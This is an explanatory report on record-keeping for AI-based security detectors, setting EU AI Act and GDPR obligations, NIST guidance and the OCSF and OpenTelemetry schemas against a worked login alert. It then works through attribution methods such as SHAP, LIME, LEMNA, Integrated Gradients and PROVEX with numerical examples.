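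The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, applies the exclusion from the high-risk class to a system very similar to those in an ordinary SOC. The system monitors traffic on an electricity grid's communication networks, flags anomalies and alerts security staff. It runs independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid.

Other examples on the page are harder to reconcile. Anomaly detection in grid operating data is high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. But the page also lists as out of scope a system that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. A person makes the decision in both cases. The difference seems to be how closely the output is tied to critical functions, which a vendor may find hard to judge in advance.

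Suppose a detector on a water company's control network isolates a pump controller whenever it suspects malware. Its purpose is cybersecurity, but a false alarm could stop the pump. Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The provider decides the intended purpose, but the second test applies whatever the provider intended. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, lists six kinds of safety function, including controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. A company whose detector can act on physical equipment would be unwise to rely on the word "solely".

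A detector can also count as high-risk if it is used to monitor staff, which is probably the more likely route for an ordinary business. Recital 57 describes systems that monitor or evaluate people at work as high-risk. A company might buy an account-misuse detector for security, to find stolen passwords. If managers later use its scores to rank employees by "insider risk" and decide whom to discipline, that use looks much more like evaluating workers. Recital 55 does not apply here, because it concerns safety components.

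Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, but *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that systems that profile individuals can never use it. A detector that learns each person's login habits comes close to the ordinary meaning of profiling, though this matters only if Annex III covers the detector's use.

Classification also affects who can demand an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the provision giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. An employee dismissed over an insider-risk score could use this right, but someone harmed by a grid detector's decision could not, because it excludes critical infrastructure. An opinion piece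 from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, adds that the right matters only where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't already provide one.

### When a lockout is an automated decision

The GDPR applies now, whether or not a detector is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

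An alert that waits for an analyst normally falls outside the article. An automatic account lockout meets the "solely automated" condition, so whether the article applies then depends on the lockout's effects. An employee who regains access after a ten-minute phone call has probably not suffered anything comparable to a legal effect. A seller whose only income comes through an online marketplace, and who is locked out for two weeks, has a much stronger case, as does a bank customer who can't pay the rent because of a lockout.

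Where Article 22 applies, an organization may still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The GDPR's recital 71 lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorize automated decisions, but the recital doesn't itself exempt security lockouts.

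Adding a human reviewer may not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. EU data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right because the lender that received it drew strongly on it. Nobody has settled how far that reasoning extends to security, but Article 22 may still apply if a SOC's junior analysts glance at each case for a few seconds and lock every account scoring above 0.85.

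In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the same court held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. An organization that can't reconstruct which data its detector used will struggle to give such an account, so the duty to explain in practice gives it a reason to keep records.

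### Guidance without legal force

American guidance covers more of what analysts asked for, but it is voluntary unless a contract, insurer or sector regulator requires an organization to follow it.

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, those reasons should be meaningful to the person who receives them, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a one-line reason that nobody understands would satisfy it. Knowledge limits have the clearest consequence for logging, because a detector can signal that it is outside its limits only if it can detect, for instance, that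 half its inputs never arrived.

NIST's newer document is more specific to security, but it is a preliminary draft. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues released *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025), numbered IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, conducting AI-enabled cyber defense and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. A learned detector belongs in the first two, because it is an AI system that somebody could attack and also a tool of defense.

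Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that, on defense, the draft aims to identify opportunities for using AI to improve security. The draft adds considerations to the outcomes in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which is itself voluntary. Those outcomes are general. For example, one is that an organization correlates information from multiple sources, but it does not specify whether a detector should store its threshold. A SOC could use the profile to decide what its detector is for, but would still have to choose which fields to record.

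The profile is not yet settled NIST advice. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and in June the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI [sic] Profile*, listed its status as reviewing comments. According to *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight*, the next step is an initial public draft.

A third piece of guidance covers operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise operators to understand AI's risks, assess whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe failure. This advice is more useful to the water company than classifying its detector would be. However lawyers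 interpret "solely", the pump should keep running safely if the detector is wrong, and the logs should show who or what isolated the controller.

### Two public schemas

A schema defines which fields a record has and what each one means. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open project that security and cloud companies started in 2022, gives security tools a common vocabulary, so that one vendor's "source IP" and another's "client address" become the same field. OCSF represents alerts as "detection findings".

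A detection finding in OCSF has an identifier, a title, times, a severity and a status. It can also hold evidence, related events, confidence and risk scores, and a description of the "analytic" that produced it, including the analytic's version and type, such as machine learning. OCSF marks fields as required, recommended or optional. A record that lacks a required field fails the schema's check, but the requirement has no legal force. Most of the fields that would help explain an alert are recommended or optional.

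OpenTelemetry comes from software operations and describes how programs ran. Its logs record individual events, its metrics record quantities over time, and its traces follow one request through several programs. All the steps in a trace share an identifier. If a detector's engineers pass that identifier along, someone can follow a login from the arrival of its log entry, through feature calculation and the model run, to the alert in the SIEM.

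OCSF and OpenTelemetry fit together reasonably well, since OCSF records what the detector found and OpenTelemetry records how the software got there. But engineers often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure delays but can't be relied on to reconstruct a particular login, so decision records need to be exempt from sampling.

### One login alert, field by field

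Suppose an employee's account logs in from a country and a device it has never used, then downloads an unusually large amount of data. The detector turns these facts into three yes-or-no features and produces a score of 0.90. The SOC's threshold is 0.60, so the system raises an alert.

The table shows a completed decision record for that alert, with invented names, times and quantities. "Custom" means the field has no obvious standard place, so the SOC or its vendor would have to define one.

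| Field | Question it answers | Login alert | Nearest place in the schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to raw events | What did the detector receive? | Login entry at 09:02; 37 file-server entries from 09:05 to 09:38 | OCSF evidence and related events; OpenTelemetry trace identifier |
| Feature values | What did the model see? | New country: yes. New device: yes. Large download: yes (2.4 GB) | Custom |
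| Baselines | New or large compared with what? | Previous 90 days: one country, two devices, largest daily download 0.3 GB | Custom; recent OCSF versions can describe baselines for anomalies |
| Missing inputs | What did the detector fail to see? | No cloud-storage log from 09:20 to 09:35; software counted those bytes as zero | Custom |
| Model version | Which model produced the score? | Login-risk model 3.4, with a digital fingerprint of the file | OCSF analytic version |
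| Feature-code version | How did software compute the values? | Build 218; location database of 1 March | OpenTelemetry service version; custom for the database |
| Score | How strongly did the model react? | 0.90 | OCSF confidence or risk score |
| Threshold | Why did this become an alert? | 0.60, in use since 12 January | Custom |
| Explanation, method and settings | Why this score, and could someone reproduce the reason? | One attribution per feature; method, software version, comparison data, random seed | Custom |
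| Delivery | Did anyone get to see it? | Alert raised at 09:41; no suppression rule applied | OCSF status, partly |
| Analyst action | Who did what, and on what grounds? | Analyst opened the alert at 09:58 and ended the session at 10:06 because the employee didn't answer the phone; no automatic action | OCSF status and comment |
| Later outcome | Was it an attack? | No. Two days later, a travel booking and a laptop-replacement ticket explained the login | OCSF verdict |

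OCSF has separate fields for confidence and risk, and vendors can reasonably disagree about which one should hold a model's score. Both fields take whole numbers, so 0.90 becomes 90 with no loss of information. But 0.597 becomes 60, and if the alert threshold is 0.60, a reader would wonder why no alert followed. It is safer to store the exact score as well. A score of 0.90 can be read as a 90% chance of an attack only if someone has checked the detector's scores against real outcomes.

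Action and outcome need separate fields because they can conflict. The analyst was right to end the session given what was known at 10:06, even though the login turned out to be harmless. If the SOC stored only "escalated" and later trained a model on that label, the model would learn to treat business travel as an attack. Unknown outcomes should also be recorded as unknown, because closing an alert without investigating it is not evidence that the login was benign.

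If software had locked the account, the action field should record that, since Article 22's application may depend on whether a person made the decision. If a triage agent had handled the alert, the field would also include its searches.

### What an analyst can check

A feature value is a claim about raw events, and some claims are easier to check than others.

The download is the easiest to check, because an analyst can add up the bytes in the 37 file-server entries and compare the total with 2.4 GB. The missing-inputs field records that the cloud-storage log was absent for 15 minutes, so the true figure may be higher. The gap doesn't weaken this alert, but it would matter a great deal for an account whose download looked normal during those 15 minutes.

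The login entry contains an internet address but no country, so software looks up the country in a location database. These databases make mistakes, and a company VPN or a phone network abroad can make someone appear to be in the wrong place. An analyst can check the country in another database if the record includes the original address.

"New device" is even harder to verify. The raw entry shows an identifier that the account has never used before, but not whether the employee got a new laptop, cleared the browser's stored data, or had their password stolen. The analyst can therefore confirm the value the software computed without knowing whether the device is new.

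Both "new" features are also claims that something was absent from earlier logins. Checking them requires those logins, which the SOC may have deleted. A stored baseline ("one country, two devices, 90 days") preserves the claim after the raw entries are gone, but nobody can then verify it independently.

Other features have no raw counterpart. A neural network may condense an entire session into a few hundred internal numbers that don't appear in any log, so a record can at best link to the events that went in. A feature can also be easy to check without being useful. In the Oslo study, anybody could confirm the hop counter of 254 in the packet, but it didn't help in recognizing a scan.

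### The alerts that nobody saw

A SOC can miss an attack for several reasons. The detector may have scored the event too low to raise an alert. If the score was high enough, a suppression rule may have hidden the alert, perhaps one that an analyst wrote months ago to silence a noisy backup server, or the SIEM may have merged it into an older alert. The log may also never have arrived, so the detector scored nothing. In each case the analyst sees no new alert, but the fix is different.

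A suppressed alert should keep its full record, with the rule that hid it, the rule's author and an expiry date. OCSF's "suppressed" status describes a finding that somebody reviewed and judged benign or false. Using it for alerts that a rule hid automatically would wrongly suggest that a person had reviewed them.

A smaller record is enough for events below the threshold: the identifiers, feature values, missing inputs, score and versions. Attacks are too rare for keeping only a random sample of these records to work. The detector described earlier scores a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and catches 99% of those. It misses one attack event every ten days, among roughly ten million events that raised no alert. A SOC that reviewed 100 of those events at random each day would expect to find a missed attack about once in 270 years.

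Complete low-score records also let the SOC look up how the detector scored an attack that it later learns of from another source. If the stolen account scored 0.58, a lower threshold might have caught it, but would also have produced more false alerts, which the SOC can count from the same records. If it scored 0.03, the threshold wasn't the problem. Engineers can also use the stored scores to watch for drift.

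### Replaying the decision

An engineer can use the record to rerun the decision. Running the saved model on the stored feature values tests whether the model produces 0.90. Starting from the raw events also tests the feature code.

Suppose that, a month later, the stored values still give 0.90 but the raw events give 0.41. The model hasn't changed, so the engineer should look at the features. The most likely cause is the baseline. If the software compares the login with the account's current history, that history now includes the login itself and everything the employee did on the rest of the trip, so the country and laptop no longer count as new. A correct replay has to use the history as it stood at 09:02 on the day of the login.

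The location database raises the same problem, as would a list of known malicious addresses. Both change frequently, and people often don't treat these changes as new versions of the detector, so the feature-code row includes the database's date.

A replay may not match the original score exactly, because neural networks can give slightly different results on different hardware when the order of additions changes the rounding. A replay that returns 0.8999 is good enough for this alert. If the original score were 0.6001, the same difference would remove the alert, and the SOC should treat the original record as authoritative.

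To reproduce an explanation, an engineer needs the random seed and any reference events that the explanation method used for comparison. Without them, the engineer can reproduce the score and still get a different list of reasons.

### Retention, privacy and cost

Decision records are small compared with telemetry. Assume 300 bytes for a compact record and 50 kilobytes for a full one that includes the explanation and copies of the relevant raw events. The example detector, with a million events and about 1,010 alerts a day, would then need roughly the following for six months:

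- Compact records for every event: 55 gigabytes
- Full records for alerts only: 9 gigabytes
- Full records for every event: 9 terabytes

It is sensible to keep compact records for every event and full records for alerts, including suppressed ones. This also saves computing time. If an explanation method runs the model 1,000 times per event, explaining every event would take a billion extra runs a day, compared with about a million for alerts alone. Engineers can compute an explanation for a low-scoring event later if someone asks and the inputs still exist.

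Copying the raw events into the record matters because SOCs often delete bulky network data within weeks, and a record kept for a year is much less useful if all its links lead to deleted files. A copy of 38 log entries takes little storage, but if the detector reads full network traffic, the copy could take a lot, and the SOC may have to keep only the flow records.

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep records for at least six months once the duty applies. Other SOCs have to choose their own period, and the time they take to discover an intrusion is a better guide than the cost of storage. A SOC that usually discovers intrusions after eight months gets little use from records it deletes after six. It can keep model files and feature code for longer at low cost, since there are far fewer of them. The SOC should add the outcome as a dated entry and leave the original unchanged, so that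 nobody can quietly rewrite what the detector reported at the time.

Privacy law, by contrast, limits what a detector can record. Under the GDPR, an organization must not collect more personal data than its purpose requires or keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The login record shows where an employee was, when they were working, what equipment they had and how much they downloaded. At a million events a day, such records form a detailed history of the whole workforce, most of whom have done nothing to attract attention. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so it does not justify keeping everything.

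A SOC can avoid some of the conflict by replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere, so that an engineer studying scores doesn't learn whose login it was. Coded data still counts as personal data under the GDPR as long as somebody can reverse the code, but the risk of misuse is lower. The SOC can also shorten compact records to a score and a version after a few months, though it can then no longer replay those events. Deciding whether to record file names is harder. An analyst checking the 2.4 GB download will want to know whether it was holiday photographs or the customer database, but the file names that show this may also reveal an employee's medical leave.

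Detailed records can also help attackers learn what the detector overlooks, so the SOC should limit who can read them.

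## How explanation methods work out which features mattered

The decision record for the login alert has a row for the explanation, with one attribution per feature. The attributions depend on the method, so a SOC can correctly run several methods on the same model and login and get different numbers.

The detector received three features: a new country (A), a new device (B) and a large download (C). With so few, an engineer can run the model on all eight on/off combinations.

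| Features present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Only the full combination passes the SOC's threshold of 0.60. The features reinforce one another. A new country adds 0.08 to the score of an otherwise ordinary login, but it adds 0.70 if the login already has a new device and a large download. The methods differ mainly in how they attribute that extra increase to the features.

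Switching off a yes-or-no feature is easy. For a numeric feature like packet size, software has to substitute another value, such as zero, an average or the value from a different event. Some substitutions create inputs that no real system could produce.

### Taking features away

The simplest method removes one feature, reruns the model and records how far the score falls:

dropᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

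*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) lists this method as occlusion. It needs the model's scores for altered inputs but no access to the model's internals, and it takes one extra run per feature. For the login alert, the score drops by 0.70 for the country, 0.70 for the device and 0.40 for the download.

Those drops sum to 1.80, although the score rose by only 0.88, from 0.02 to 0.90. The sum is larger because removing the country also removes everything it added in combination with the other two features, and removing the device removes much of the same amount again. The drops therefore can't be read as shares of the score.

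Removal can also understate a feature's importance. Suppose a file contains two known malicious addresses, and either one is enough for a score of 0.90. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.90, so both drops are zero and neither address appears to have mattered.

A counterfactual explanation uses the threshold as well. Software looks for the smallest change that would have prevented the alert:

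minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

where x is the event, x′ an altered version, d a measure of distance and t the threshold. The login has three such explanations, because removing any one feature cancels the alert. With a known device the score would have been 0.20, with a familiar country also 0.20, and with a small download 0.50. The alert needed all three features, even though the download's drop is much smaller than the others.

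If the SOC lowered its threshold to 0.45, a login with a small download would still raise an alert, so "small download" would no longer be a counterfactual, even though the model and all eight scores stayed the same. An engineer can't check this kind of explanation without knowing what the threshold was when the alert was raised.

The search gets harder with more features. A detector with 39 yes-or-no features has 39 possible single changes, 741 pairs and 9,139 triples, so practical tools take shortcuts or limit which features may change. Someone also has to define distance, such as by deciding whether a different country is a bigger change than a drop in download size from 2.4 GB to 0.3 GB. DeepAID, which Bhusal and colleagues give as a security example, finds the closest event with the opposite prediction and presents the differences as the explanation.

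### Dividing the score

Shapley values solve the problem of the 1.80. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and M is the total number of features. This is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when feature i is added.

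Three features have six possible orders. For the new country:

- In two orders it comes first and adds 0.08.
- In one order it follows only the device and adds 0.40.
- In one order it follows only the download and adds 0.14.
- In two orders it comes last and adds 0.70.

The average is (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.14 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 6 = 0.35. The device has the same value by symmetry, and the download has a value of 0.18. The three values add up to 0.88, exactly the rise in the score.

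Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on these values. They proved that only one way of dividing a score into a sum of feature contributions has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the baseline add up to the model's score.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

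The proof settles how to divide the scores once all the f(S) are known. It doesn't settle what an absent feature should look like. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average score given the features in S, and the usual software estimates it by filling the gaps with values from a background set of events. That background set is a choice, and it changes the answer. For a linear model with independent features, their formula reduces to

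φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the feature "new country" a weight of 1, and a login comes from a new country. If the login is compared with a background set from the sales team, where 40% of logins come from a new country, the feature gets an attribution of 0.60. With the same model and login but a background set from the accounts department, where the share is 1%, the feature gets 0.99.

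Without the download, the model's score falls by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, which raises no alert. The download's Shapley value is only 0.18, so an analyst could easily subtract that from 0.90 and wrongly conclude that the alert would have stood at 0.72. A Shapley value is a share of the credit, averaged over many combinations that never occurred, whereas the drop of 0.40 is the effect of removing one feature from this particular login. An analyst who wants to know whether a small download would have prevented the alert needs the drop, and an engineer adding up credit over thousands of alerts may well want the Shapley value.

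An exact calculation needs the score of every combination of features, which means eight scores for the login and about 550 billion for a detector with 39 features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a fast exact method for models in general. Most tools therefore estimate the result. *AcME* (2021), which presents a faster alternative, says that Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP save time by using the internal structure of decision trees and neural networks. These two methods therefore need access to the model's internals as well as its scores.

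### Imitating the model near one event

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the detector's behavior around one event and reads the explanation off the simple model. It works as follows:

1. Describe the event as a list of switches, such as words present in an email or features present in a login.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random groups of them, and run the detector on each copy.
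3. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g that minimizes Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², using at most K features.

The weights in g are the explanation, typically a short list of features with positive or negative numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The same method could reveal that a phishing detector had learned the quirks of one mail server.

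The width σ controls how quickly distant copies lose influence, and it can change the attributions a lot. The login has only eight combinations of features, so LIME's regression can use them all instead of a random sample. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the attributions are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.23. If every combination has equal weight, they fall to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.16. With an extremely narrow width, they approach 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40, the drops from removing one feature at a time. The decision record needs to include the width because there is no theorem for choosing the right one.

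The simple model also doesn't match the detector exactly. In the version with halved weights, it gives the login 0.79, while the detector gave it 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this error on the altered copies and showing it to the user, which seems a good idea for security alerts too.

Lundberg and Lee found that a different set of weights makes the same regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy with |z| features switched on the weight

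π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features from M. The formula gives infinite weight to the copy with everything on and the copy with everything off, which forces the simple model to match 0.90 and 0.02 exactly. With three features, the other six copies each get a weight of one third, and the regression returns 0.35, 0.35 and 0.18.

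Both methods need only scores for inputs the engineer chooses, although Kernel SHAP also needs the background events. They have to sample when there are many features. A run of 5,000 copies covers a tiny fraction of 550 billion combinations, and another run draws different ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's output. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds with 5,000 copies, but a large image network took about ten minutes. The running time depends almost entirely on how long the detector takes to score one input.

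### When the boundary bends and features depend on each other

A single linear model fits badly if the detector's behavior changes sharply near the event. It also treats features as separate, which suits some data better than others. One byte of a program means little without the bytes around it. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a method for these two difficulties. Like LIME, it switches off random groups of features and uses only the detector's outputs, but it fits a mixture of K linear models:

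y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖx + εₖ), subject to Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for every k

Here πₖ is the share of component k in the mixture, βₖ holds its feature weights, and εₖ is its error. The condition on the right, the fused lasso, limits the total difference between the weights of neighboring features, so neighbors tend to appear in the explanation together.

The expectation-maximization algorithm fits the mixture. It starts with initial estimates of the components, assigns each altered copy to one of them, refits each component to the copies assigned to it, and repeats until the estimates barely change. LEMNA then picks the component that best matches the detector near the event and ranks the features by that component's weights.

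No single linear formula fits all eight login scores, but a mixture of two fits them exactly if each can include a constant. For logins with no more than one of the features, the score is 0.02 + 0.08A + 0.08B + 0.04C. For logins with two or three, it is −0.90 + 0.70A + 0.70B + 0.40C. The second formula covers the alert, so the alert's weights are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40. A mixture can therefore be more accurate near the event than LIME's compromise of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.23, and still give a person a readable list of weights.

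Guo and colleagues used LEMNA to explain a network that finds where functions begin in program code. Given the bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, the network correctly marked 83 as the start, and LEMNA highlighted the run of 90s before it. Compilers often insert those bytes as padding between functions, so the explanation makes sense to a specialist.

Their settings differ greatly between tasks. S was 0.0001 for program bytes and 10,000 for a detector of malicious PDF files, whose features are more independent. The larger value effectively turns the grouping off. Taken literally, the smaller one means that no two weights within a component can differ by more than 0.0001, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. The grouping also assumes that neighboring columns belong together. That is reasonable for bytes, but somebody chose the column order in a table of login features, and "new country" may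 sit next to "large download" for no reason.

One explanation took about ten seconds with 500 altered copies. At that speed, explaining the example detector's 1,010 daily alerts one after another would take just under three hours.

### Following the score back through the network

An engineer with access to a neural network's internals can use its gradients. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network calculates it for every feature.

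Gradients can understate a feature's influence on the events the network is most certain about. In a logistic model with weight w, the gradient is w × s × (1 − s), where s is the score. It is 0.09w at a score of 0.90 but only about 0.001w at 0.999. The feature has the same weight in both cases, but its apparent influence shrinks by a factor of 90 because the score has almost no room left to rise. Guo and colleagues call the extreme case the "zero gradient" problem.

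Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a reference input x′ and ends at the event x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral in small steps, each with its own backward pass. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

If the login detector blends smoothly between its eight scores, its gradients at the alert are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40, the same as the drops. Integrated Gradients, starting from a login with none of the features, gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.18, the same as the Shapley values. But another network could give the same eight scores and behave differently between them. For example, its score might rise steeply only when "new country" is above 0.9. Its Integrated Gradients could then differ, even though no real login has a feature value between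 yes and no.

DeepLIFT also compares the event with a reference, but it does so in a single backward pass. Take a unit in a network that adds two inputs and never outputs more than 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either input does nothing, so both gradients are zero. Compared with a reference where both inputs are 0, the output has risen by 1 and the sum by 2. DeepLIFT credits each input with half the rise, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the features. Its contributions obey a rule that Lundberg and Lee quote as "summation-to-delta":

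Σᵢ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

where r is the reference. The user chooses r, which should represent a typical, uninformative input.

Zero is often a poor reference for security data because neither method gives credit to a feature whose value equals its reference. If a connection looked suspicious because the machine had made no earlier name lookup, the feature "earlier lookups" is 0. With an all-zero reference, that feature would get no credit even though it raised the score. An ordinary benign event is a better reference, but the SOC has to decide what counts as ordinary.

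Both methods also need a differentiable model. A random forest changes its score in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A SOC whose vendor keeps the neural network private can't compute gradients either.

### Showing similar cases

Instead of dividing up the score, software can retrieve past events that resemble the new one. Nadeem and colleagues group several such methods together, including nearest neighbors and prototypes, which are examples chosen to represent a class. A basic version ranks stored events by distance:

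d(x, z) = √ Σᵢ ((xᵢ − zᵢ) / sᵢ)²

The scale sᵢ keeps one feature from dominating the rest. Without it, a download of 2.4 billion bytes would outweigh a difference of 1 in "new country", and the nearest cases would just be logins with similar download sizes.

For the login alert, the search might return an earlier login that had the same three features and that an analyst had traced to a business trip. That finding provides new evidence about the current alert, which an attribution does not.

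However, a match on raw features doesn't show how the detector reached its score, because the network may represent two logins very differently even when their raw features are similar. Software can instead measure the distance between the network's internal representations, which reflects the model's processing more closely but requires access to those representations. With either method, the SOC needs an archive of past events with reliable outcomes.

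### Extracting rules and trees

A rule explanation states conditions under which the verdict stays the same. Anchors, the method that Bhusal and colleagues use as their example, looks for a short rule R such that

P( verdict for z = verdict for x | z satisfies R ) ≥ τ

where z is an altered copy of the event and τ is a target such as 0.95. "New country and new device" isn't enough for the login alert, since that combination scores only 0.50 with a small download. The rule has to name all three features.

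A rule of this kind identifies what was sufficient for the verdict, whereas a counterfactual identifies what was necessary. In the earlier file with two malicious addresses, either address is enough to trigger the alert, so a rule can name just one, but a counterfactual has to remove both because the alert would still fire if one remained.

To explain a whole model, an engineer can run the detector on many events and train a decision tree on its verdicts. For the login detector, a tree with three questions is enough: is the country new, is the device new, and is the download large? The tree predicts an alert only if all three answers are yes. It reproduces every verdict but not the scores, so a near miss at 0.50 looks the same as an ordinary login at 0.02.

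Engineers usually judge such a tree by how often it agrees with the detector, but that figure can be meaningless when alerts are rare. A tree that never raises an alert would agree 99.9% of the time with a detector that raises 1,010 alerts on a million events. Engineers therefore need to check agreement separately on the events that the detector flagged. A good tree can still be very useful for finding shortcuts that a detector has learned, and some audits have used trees this way.

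### Explaining why something looks unusual

Anomaly detectors need a slightly different treatment. When the score is the reconstruction error, its formula is

s(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed value of feature i. Each term looks like a ready-made attribution, since it is the difference between what the detector received and what it expected. Software can rank the terms without any further runs of the model.

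The reconstruction errors for individual features can mislead when the features are related. Suppose packets and bytes normally rise together, and the detector has learned to reconstruct both from one shared number. A connection has an average number of packets (0 on a standardized scale) but far too many bytes (4). The closest match on the normal pattern is 2 for both, so each feature has a squared error of 4. The explanation therefore attributes the anomaly equally to both features, although only the byte count was unusual.

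Unusual activity may also involve a chain of events, which a list of features describes badly. A provenance graph represents activity on a computer as processes, files and network connections, linked by recorded actions. One link might record that a web server started a command shell, and another that the shell opened a connection to an outside address.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector that works on such graphs. KAIROS keeps a running summary of each process, file and connection, and uses it to predict the type of the next action, such as a read, a write or the start of a program. The prediction error is the anomaly score. KAIROS adds up these scores in 15-minute windows and combines suspicious windows into one alert. PROVEX takes the 25 most anomalous events in each window and up to 20 suspicious items, and looks for the links that influenced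 their scores.

It does this with masks. A mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that fades links in or out of the graph while the model runs again. PROVEX uses three methods that find masks in different ways:

- **GraphMask** searches for a small set of links that keeps the anomaly score close to its original value.
- **GNNExplainer** looks for the links around one event that most influenced the prediction.
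- **VA-TGExplainer** learns a range for each link's importance, from which it draws many possible masks.

VA-TGExplainer computes the mask value for the link between items i and j as

mᵢⱼ = sigmoid( μᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ × σᵢⱼ )

where μ sets the typical importance, σ the uncertainty, and ε is random noise. A link with a high value and little spread matters consistently, while a wide spread suggests that another link could take its place. PROVEX uses that spread internally but doesn't yet pass it on in its final report, so the analyst misses potentially the most useful part of the method.

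In a simulated attack on a web server, GraphMask gave a weight of 0.85 to the server starting a shell, 0.79 to the shell's action on a file in a temporary folder, and 0.72 to its connection to an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that the explanations justify false alarms just as readily as real attacks, and cite a harmless but rare maintenance task that the detector had flagged.

GraphMask selects links that preserve the detector's estimate of how unlikely the action was. The published objective for VA-TGExplainer minimizes the error in predicting the action that took place, so it favors links that make the action easier to predict. For a suspicious event, the two methods may therefore select different links. Dhanuka and Rastogi treat agreement among the explainers as a reason for confidence, but disagreement might only mean that the explainers were optimizing different objectives.

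PROVEX needs the model, the graph and the stored summaries. GraphMask takes one to two seconds per event, and VA-TGExplainer takes three to five. In the attack data, 10,833 of 118,635 events exceeded the threshold for high prediction error. Explaining all of them with the slower method would take 9 to 15 hours, so PROVEX explains only the top few.

### Models that explain themselves

A designer can avoid adding an explainer afterwards by building a self-explaining model.

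Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, did so for Android malware. DREBIN lists what an app contains, including its permissions, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. The researchers' data had about 545,000 such features, each either present or absent. Training gives every feature a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of those present:

f(x) = Σ wₛ over every feature s in the app

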